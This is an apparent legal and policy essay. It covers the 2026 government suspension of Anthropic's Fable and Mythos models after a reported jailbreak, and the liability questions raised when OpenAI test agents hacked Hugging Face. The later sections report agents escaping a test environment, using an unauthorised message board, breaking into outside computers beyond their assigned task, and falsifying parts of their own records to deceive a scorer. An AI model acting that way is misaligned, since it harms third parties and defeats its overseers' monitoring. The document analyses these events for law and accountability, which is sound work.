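On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected organisations, for use in defending computer systems. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

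The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government therefore caused the suspension, though it had ordered a narrower restriction.

Commerce's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

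Officials described the danger differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts a claim by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He said that another part of the department made such assessments.

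Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples were not very dangerous, but weaker evidence about what else the same jailbreak might have allowed. Anthropic also had an obvious stake in the result. Without access to the government's evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether the government had found something worse.

On June 26 Commerce let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls, after 18 days. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Under the conditions described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Commerce could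 reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI announced on June 26 that it would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the administration had approved. About 20 customers had approval, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users*. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default.

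President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that asked developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The National Security Agency would run classified tests to help decide which models the order covered. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly bars its use to create a mandatory licence.

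In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said companies still chose their timing and scope, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route, which a developer that had watched Fable disappear would reasonably take as a threat.

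The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The public record therefore supports ARI's complaint about unspecified criteria. The word "regularly" is harder to confirm, because the record shows only one order, one acknowledged request, and anonymous reports of wider control.

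### Can using a chatbot be an export?

Commerce relied on export-control law, which usually restricts sending goods, software or technical information abroad. The department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers, but that no earlier letter was nearly this broad.

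Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis uncertain. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, yet the order covered every foreign national. The rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

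The government's best reply is that a model's answers can transfer technology. A foreign laboratory could collect enough of them to train a rival model, and a single answer might contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. These risks could justify restricting particular answers, but they are a poor reason to stop a Canadian from using Fable for harmless tasks such as writing a speech.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, challenged the order in court on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a judge may never decide whether they were lawful.

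Commerce could impose the order whether or not Anthropic was at fault. If the company had disobeyed, fault would have mattered for criminal liability, because violating an export-control order is a crime only if the violation is wilful, as a US Department of Justice court filing explains. Commerce can impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness.

### Restraint without blame

In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner distinguish punishment, which condemns a person for past wrongdoing, from coercion meant to prevent future harm. They write mainly about individuals, such as people the state detains because it thinks they are dangerous. They accept that the state has a duty to prevent harm, but warn that governments can avoid the safeguards of a criminal trial by calling a measure "preventive".

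Refusing a licence to a blameless company is not a punishment, and neither is an EU order to withdraw a carefully tested model. But a refusal can cost the company more than a fine would, and good behaviour does not protect the company from refusal. An official could block a safe product by mistake, and the company would have no trial at which to prove the error.

A fair hold therefore needs at least five safeguards. The table applies them to the Fable order.

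| Safeguard | Why it matters | What Anthropic received |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The company can prepare before it launches | None for this kind of restriction |
| Evidence | The company can correct mistakes | Only verbal evidence at first, by its own account |
| Reasons | A reviewer can check the decision | Legal citations, but no specific security concern |
| A time limit | A temporary hold cannot quietly become a ban | No announced end date |
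| Independent review | Somebody other than the accuser decides | Negotiations with the government that issued the order |

In a real emergency, officials may have to act before they can provide all of this, but they could still give reasons within a day or two. An applicant for a nuclear licence also knows the requirements before it builds, whereas Anthropic learned three days after its launch that it needed a licence.

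Clear criteria matter especially for jailbreaks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that nobody can yet make a useful model impossible to misuse. If any jailbreak justified a ban, officials could ban whichever models they chose. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first criterion is the most useful, because withdrawing a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

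### What a court could review

American courts normally set aside an agency's decision if it was arbitrary or exceeded the agency's legal powers, as MetLife's successful lawsuit showed. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that provides this review. So Anthropic would have had to argue that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The first argument rarely succeeds, and the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

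OpenAI, by contrast, would have had no formal decision to challenge, because it had received only a request. Courts can order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed, but only if the law requires the agency to decide, and a voluntary framework creates no such requirement.

The Constitution offers more help because it forbids the federal government to take property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near restricted military airspace in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, even though the case concerned national security. Anthropic could have made a similar argument about its existing business and customer contracts.

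Due process sometimes allows the government to act before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to close dangerous mines immediately because the owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. By that reasoning, the Fable order's sudden start was easier to defend than the lack of a clear way to contest it.

Free speech protections could impose stricter limits. In The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026), John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said that people who develop and use AI have a constitutional right to share and receive information. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring cinemas to get a censor's approval for every film. It held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and quickly either approve the film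 or go to court.

Courts have not settled whether the same rule applies to AI. Federal appeals courts disagree about when computer code counts as speech, and the government could argue that it was restricting what a model does rather than what anyone says. That argument would be stronger for a ban on help with cyberattacks than for an order that led Anthropic to switch off an entire chatbot. The government could also violate free speech rights without a formal order. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. If AI models count as speech, Kessler's remark about tools would be useful evidence of coercion.

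### Proposals for a legal basis

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. A developer that deployed a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no passing standard, so a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had performed badly in testing. The department would later recommend a permanent system to Congress.

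ARI would give officials emergency power to halt development, internal use or release. Shortly before the Fable order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should be able to block models that outside assessment had shown to be unacceptably risky. OpenAI has asked for "a repeatable process for future model releases", which would make holds more predictable but does not settle what would justify one.

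Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a lighter approach in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), under which developers would have to register large models and disclose information about them to the government. With registration in its simplest form, officials would learn which models exist without having to judge whether each one is safe. The government could add stricter conditions as it learned more.

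| Scheme | Who decides | Test | Burden | If the regulator is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Fable order | Commerce Department | None published | In effect, the developer | The ban continues |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Department of Energy runs the tests | Whether the developer took part and supplied what was asked | The developer must cooperate, but need not prove safety | Unclear; unfinished tests might delay release |
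| ARI's emergency power | Senior officials, then a court | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | The government | The order lapses after 72 hours unless officials go to court |
| Anthropic's position | The government, after outside assessment | Unacceptable risk | Not specified in its June statements | Not specified in its June statements |
| Simple registration | Nobody judges safety | Whether the developer filed the information | The developer must file | The developer can proceed after filing |

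ARI's emergency power comes closest to the rule in *Freedman*. Officials who ordered a halt would have three days to ask a court to extend it. The halt would stay in force while the court considered the request, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. ARI also suggests halting a model whenever the developer and the regulator disagree about whether a precaution is adequate, until they resolve the dispute. Without a deadline, an ordinary disagreement could halt a model for longer than an emergency order could.

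A better rule would require the developer to hand over the model and its test results, then give the government a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to lift the hold or persuade a court to extend it. The period should pause while the developer withholds evidence.

### Delay, capture and favouritism

Even a short delay can be harmful. The order against Mythos took it away from organisations that were using it to find flaws in their own systems, so some of those flaws may have gone unfixed for longer. A deadline limits this harm, but an understaffed regulator might then let a dangerous model through because it ran out of time. The answer is to pay for enough staff. The government's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November 2026 in La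 Nación.

The same story shows the danger of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that the administration could soften the centre's findings to please technology companies. Industry leaders had already influenced the June executive order. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump put off signing a broader version after calls from Sacks and others. Anthropic has promised to provide staff and computing power for the government's testing, which is useful but could make the testers dependent on a company they test. A centre with its own budget and a duty to publish its results would be harder to capture.

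The most serious objection to the system as it operated in June is that decisions could depend on political favour. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When the Fable order arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. This does not prove that Commerce acted out of spite, since the administration soon restricted OpenAI too and, on Sacks's account, Anthropic had turned down a request before it received an order. But without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor Commerce could show whether the company had been treated fairly.

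The final objection is that American holds help foreign developers. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model close to the best American ones, Sacks warned that the United States could lose its lead through too much bureaucracy. Under Anthropic's first criterion, the regulator could end a hold once foreign models could do the same harm. But while an American model is well ahead, a hold of a few weeks gives defenders time to repair their systems.

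### An accord without enforcement

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

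If a signatory dismissed its auditor, the government could not fine it for breaking the accord, and a court could not order it to hire another. A laboratory that never signed would have no obligations under the accord. A company that falsely told its customers it had an auditor might violate the law on deceptive business practices, but breaking its promise to the president would not itself violate that law.

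The accord also gives no new rights to a company facing a hold. Under a statute like ARI's, the company could demand evidence and a judge's decision. Anthropic signed the accord, but if Commerce sent another letter, the company would have no more right to a hearing than it had in June.

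## The Hugging Face breach under each rule

A hold on a model's release doesn't affect tests inside the company that built it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and the main model involved was never meant for release.

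### What OpenAI knew

Two accounts of the breach appeared on August 26. OpenAI's technical report describes what the company saw and did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents behaved. Two of these researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

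Hugging Face was the main victim. Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of its working machines, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also took over a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used somebody's account at another company that OpenAI doesn't name. Neither report mentions any physical injury.

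A court would pay most attention to the warnings OpenAI received:

- On May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop.
- On July 5, another alarm led staff to discover that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI shut the service down, blocked the flaw and told the software's maker. It restarted hacking tests on July 7.
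- On July 19, after agents had escaped again through a different and previously unknown flaw, a further alarm started a new investigation. The next day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on July 16, and told Hugging Face.

OpenAI had taken precautions, including an isolated test environment, limits on network access and automatic monitoring. But it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI reported that the guardrails in those products would have identified the incident as unsafe, and conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

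Afterwards OpenAI stopped the tests, announced the breach on July 21, and on July 25 ended all training and use of the main model. It also brought in outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information, and their review did not cover its security fixes. Almost everything the public knows about OpenAI's precautions therefore comes from OpenAI. Its admissions are good evidence, because a company has little reason to invent mistakes, but nobody has independently confirmed its account of how careful it was.

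### Whose intent?

If an OpenAI employee had done what the agents did, he would probably have committed a crime. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. California's version requires the person to act "knowingly".

The agents' records look rather like evidence of intent. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. But Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who studied the intrusion said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That would not excuse a human hacker, because these laws require intent to enter without permission, not intent to do damage.

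But a court cannot convict a program, and no settled rule treats a program's reasoning as its developer's state of mind. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody at OpenAI had the intent. The staff did tell the agents to hack, but only into test software. Giving that instruction does not amount to intending a breach of Hugging Face, although the staff may have been careless about containing the agents.

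The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) argues the opposite in a lawsuit it filed on September 29. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. On OpenAI's account, staff investigated each alarm and misjudged it, which is closer to negligence. An e-mail in which a manager told them to stop looking would point to wilful blindness instead.

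LASST also relies on the California law that stops a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint's argument that OpenAI is responsible because it both developed and deployed the agents. The law helps LASST show that OpenAI caused the access, but not that OpenAI knew about it, and the hacking statute requires both. The statute's phrase "causes to be accessed" resembles the English offence of causing pollution, but the word "knowingly" prevents a court from reading the statute the way Lord Hoffmann read that offence.

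### Careless, but liable to whom?

Hugging Face would have a fairly strong argument that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had seized part of its own network, and then failed to notice for more than a week that agents were on the internet. OpenAI could answer that it had repaired the flaw it knew about and that no reasonable developer could have repaired one that nobody had discovered. That is a good defense of the escape but a weaker defense of the days that followed, because a monitor that only alerted staff would not have spoiled a test of the models' abilities.

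The harder problem is the kind of loss Hugging Face suffered, which was presumably the cost of paying people to investigate, rebuild machines and replace passwords. American courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from an injury or damage to the claimant's property. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), for example, a gas leak from an underground storage site drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles suburb. The California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover the income they lost when their customers left.

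Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its property by altering its machines. But courts disagree about whether interference with data counts as property damage, and copying a file leaves the original intact.

This would matter less if the hacker were human, because Hugging Face could sue him for a deliberate wrong such as trespass to its computers, which California allows if the intrusion harmed the system or impaired how it worked. OpenAI did not intend the intrusion, so Hugging Face would have to sue it for negligence, which may not cover the loss. Ramakrishnan calls this kind of gap a "remedial black hole" and proposes a duty of care for developers that would fill it. The duty could use his test for a malfunction. A developer would have to take reasonable care to stop its models from doing things that would be crimes or deliberate civil wrongs if a person did them, and would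 have to pay for the resulting economic loss if it did not.

Courts restrict claims for economic loss partly because they could be endless. If an attack took Hugging Face offline for a day, thousands of firms that use it might lose money. A sensible limit would let the owners of the computers the model entered recover their losses, but not everyone who depended on those computers. Even then, Hugging Face would have to prove that the developer was careless.

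Product liability would probably not help Hugging Face. OpenAI had not sold or supplied the main model to anyone. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercially available, but the copies involved ran inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards, so they were not the product customers received. The European directive would exclude Hugging Face anyway because only natural persons can claim under it.

### Rules written for AI

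The ARCH Act covers development and training, so it would not exempt an internal model. But no state had adopted the bill by July, and the harm was too small to qualify. Nobody died, no known estimate puts the property damage near $1 billion, and a website for AI developers is probably not critical infrastructure.

The draft regulatory offence, by contrast, fits the case closely. A prosecutor would have to prove only that a covered model OpenAI was testing entered somebody else's computers without permission, which OpenAI admits in its report. No outsider had directed the agents, so OpenAI would have to prove that it took all reasonable care. The unknown flaw, the quick repairs in early July and the warning to the software's maker would count in its favour. But nobody stopped the test on June 27, and leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp why the message board mattered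 when they repaired the damage in July. On the public facts, the defence would probably fail, because a proper system should have passed that information to somebody with the authority to keep the tests closed.

California's SB 53 was in force in July. OpenAI could be liable if it broke a promise in its safety framework, including one about internal use. Whether it had to report the breach is less clear. The law's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

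1. theft of, or unauthorised access to, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from certain kinds of incident
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer was testing for that behaviour

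Only the last item on the list could apply. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to falsify parts of their own records, and that about 7 per cent of the records evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored their test, but the same records would also help OpenAI's staff monitor them. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. It is odd that a law about losing control of AI leaves so much doubt about whether a developer must report an attack by 700 agents on another company. A legislature should add unauthorised entry to outside computers to the list, whether or not anybody is hurt.

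New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. In Europe, the duties on providers already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet enforce them, so it might struggle to fine OpenAI for the breach. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Copying Europeans' private data might fall under the last category. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

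The table shows the likely results. It includes California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which the state has since used against OpenAI.

| Rule | Does it cover the breach? | Who must prove what | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-crime law | Probably not | The prosecutor or claimant must prove intent or knowledge | Fine or prison; damages for the computer's owner |
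| Negligence | Yes, but perhaps not the economic loss | Hugging Face must prove carelessness, causation and a loss the law recognises | Damages |
| Product liability | Probably not | The claimant must prove a defect and causation | Damages |
| ARCH Act, if adopted | No, the harm is too small | The claimant must prove a catastrophe and causation | Damages, perhaps penalties |
| Draft offence, if enacted | Yes | The prosecutor must prove the entry; OpenAI must prove care | Fine |
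| SB 53 | Framework duties yes; incident report uncertain | The attorney general must prove a breach, but usually not fault | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Uncertain | The Commission must prove a breach, and fault if it wants a fine | Orders or a fine |
| Unfair competition and nuisance | Untested | The state must prove an unlawful, unfair or misleading practice, or unreasonable harm to the public | Court orders, repayment and penalties |

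### Two billion dollars, or a tiny developer

Now suppose the agents had destroyed $2 billion of equipment and data. Or suppose the damage was the same as in July, but the developer had 40 employees, little revenue and a model below every computing threshold.

| Rule | Damage of $2 billion | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-crime law | Still requires intent or knowledge | No change |
| Negligence | Easier to recover if the loss is property damage | No change, but the developer may be unable to pay |
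| Product liability | Still requires a product | No change |
| ARCH Act | Applies, if the loss is property damage | Does not apply |
| Draft offence | Same offence, probably a larger fine | Does not apply |
| SB 53 | The developer must report it | Does not apply |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, if the Act covers the model | No systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model |
| Unfair competition and nuisance | A stronger case | No change |

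Greater damage makes the ARCH Act apply and settles whether the breach must be reported in California, but it doesn't establish the missing intent. The type of loss matters more than the amount. If the $2 billion were income lost by Hugging Face's customers, it might not count as property damage under the ARCH Act or SB 53, and negligence law might exclude most of it.

No rule written specially for AI applies to the small developer. That leaves the general laws, which apply to companies of any size but mostly require fault. If both facts changed and the developer had $20 million, it could pay its victims at most 1 per cent of their losses. That is a strong reason for the narrow rule on dangerous capabilities that the state laws lack.

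### The lawsuits and inquiries so far

Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in either of the main lawsuits over the breach. LASST sued on its own behalf under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff obtain a court order but not damages. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the hack. This is an unusual claim of harm, but the Supreme Court of California accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health* (2023). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

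California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and withholding information from investigators. The title page cites unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, so the state doesn't need to fit the breach into SB 53's definition of an incident or prove that anyone at OpenAI intended it. But fault is still central to the case, because the state's argument relies heavily on what OpenAI knew and failed to do.

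Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Even if other laboratories had the same problem, their common practice could still be unreasonable.

According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 times that OpenAI allegedly admitted losing control of agents, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted one for each of the 700 attacking agents, they would total $3.5 million. Both sums are small for OpenAI, so the court orders matter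 more. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring, and that the lawsuit could also produce a fuller account of what happened.

Other investigations continue. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena in August, and Myrow reports that 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records. She also says that the Federal Trade Commission opened an industry-wide inquiry after the breach, although Axios reported in September that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Axios also reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a sponsor of the federal testing bill, had opened a Senate inquiry into the breach. By mid-November, no court had ruled on California's claims, and nobody had announced a settlement or a criminal charge.

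These cases could make developers less willing to admit outside investigators. LASST's complaint uses the figure of 700 agents, which became public through an investigation that OpenAI chose to allow. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from doing the same affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal duty to admit investigators after a serious incident would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer keep evidence private by refusing an investigation.

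### The Australian portal

Hugging Face discovered its own intruder and could start replacing passwords before OpenAI called. Myrow reports that an OpenAI agent also hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. The California Attorney General lists foreign government databases containing health information among the targets that OpenAI and others identified only after the Hugging Face attack. If nobody noticed the portal breach earlier, the portal's operators spent weeks unable to check what the agent had seen or close the gap it had used.

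SB 53 would not have helped Hugging Face much, because the time limit for reporting starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and the report goes to a state emergency agency, not to the victim. A better rule would require developers to monitor their tests and tell the owner of any system a model enters, perhaps within 24 hours of finding out. Earlier disclosure in June might also have made OpenAI's staff take the next alarm more seriously, though that is only a guess.

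The portal shows that Hugging Face was not an isolated case, but not how often such break-ins happen. The figure of 80 is the number of times OpenAI reported losing control, not the number of confirmed attacks. It also can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many tests the company ran, and the July experiments alone involved tens of thousands of agents. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of problematic agent behaviour, so the count depends heavily on which behaviour is included.

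One breach cannot show which rule would have prevented it. Computer-crime law, negligence and SB 53 all applied to OpenAI in July, and the breach still happened, but those laws may have prevented others. The draft offence would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to stop the test on June 27. Its effect would have depended on whether the on-call staff who made that decision knew about the offence and had the authority to act on it.
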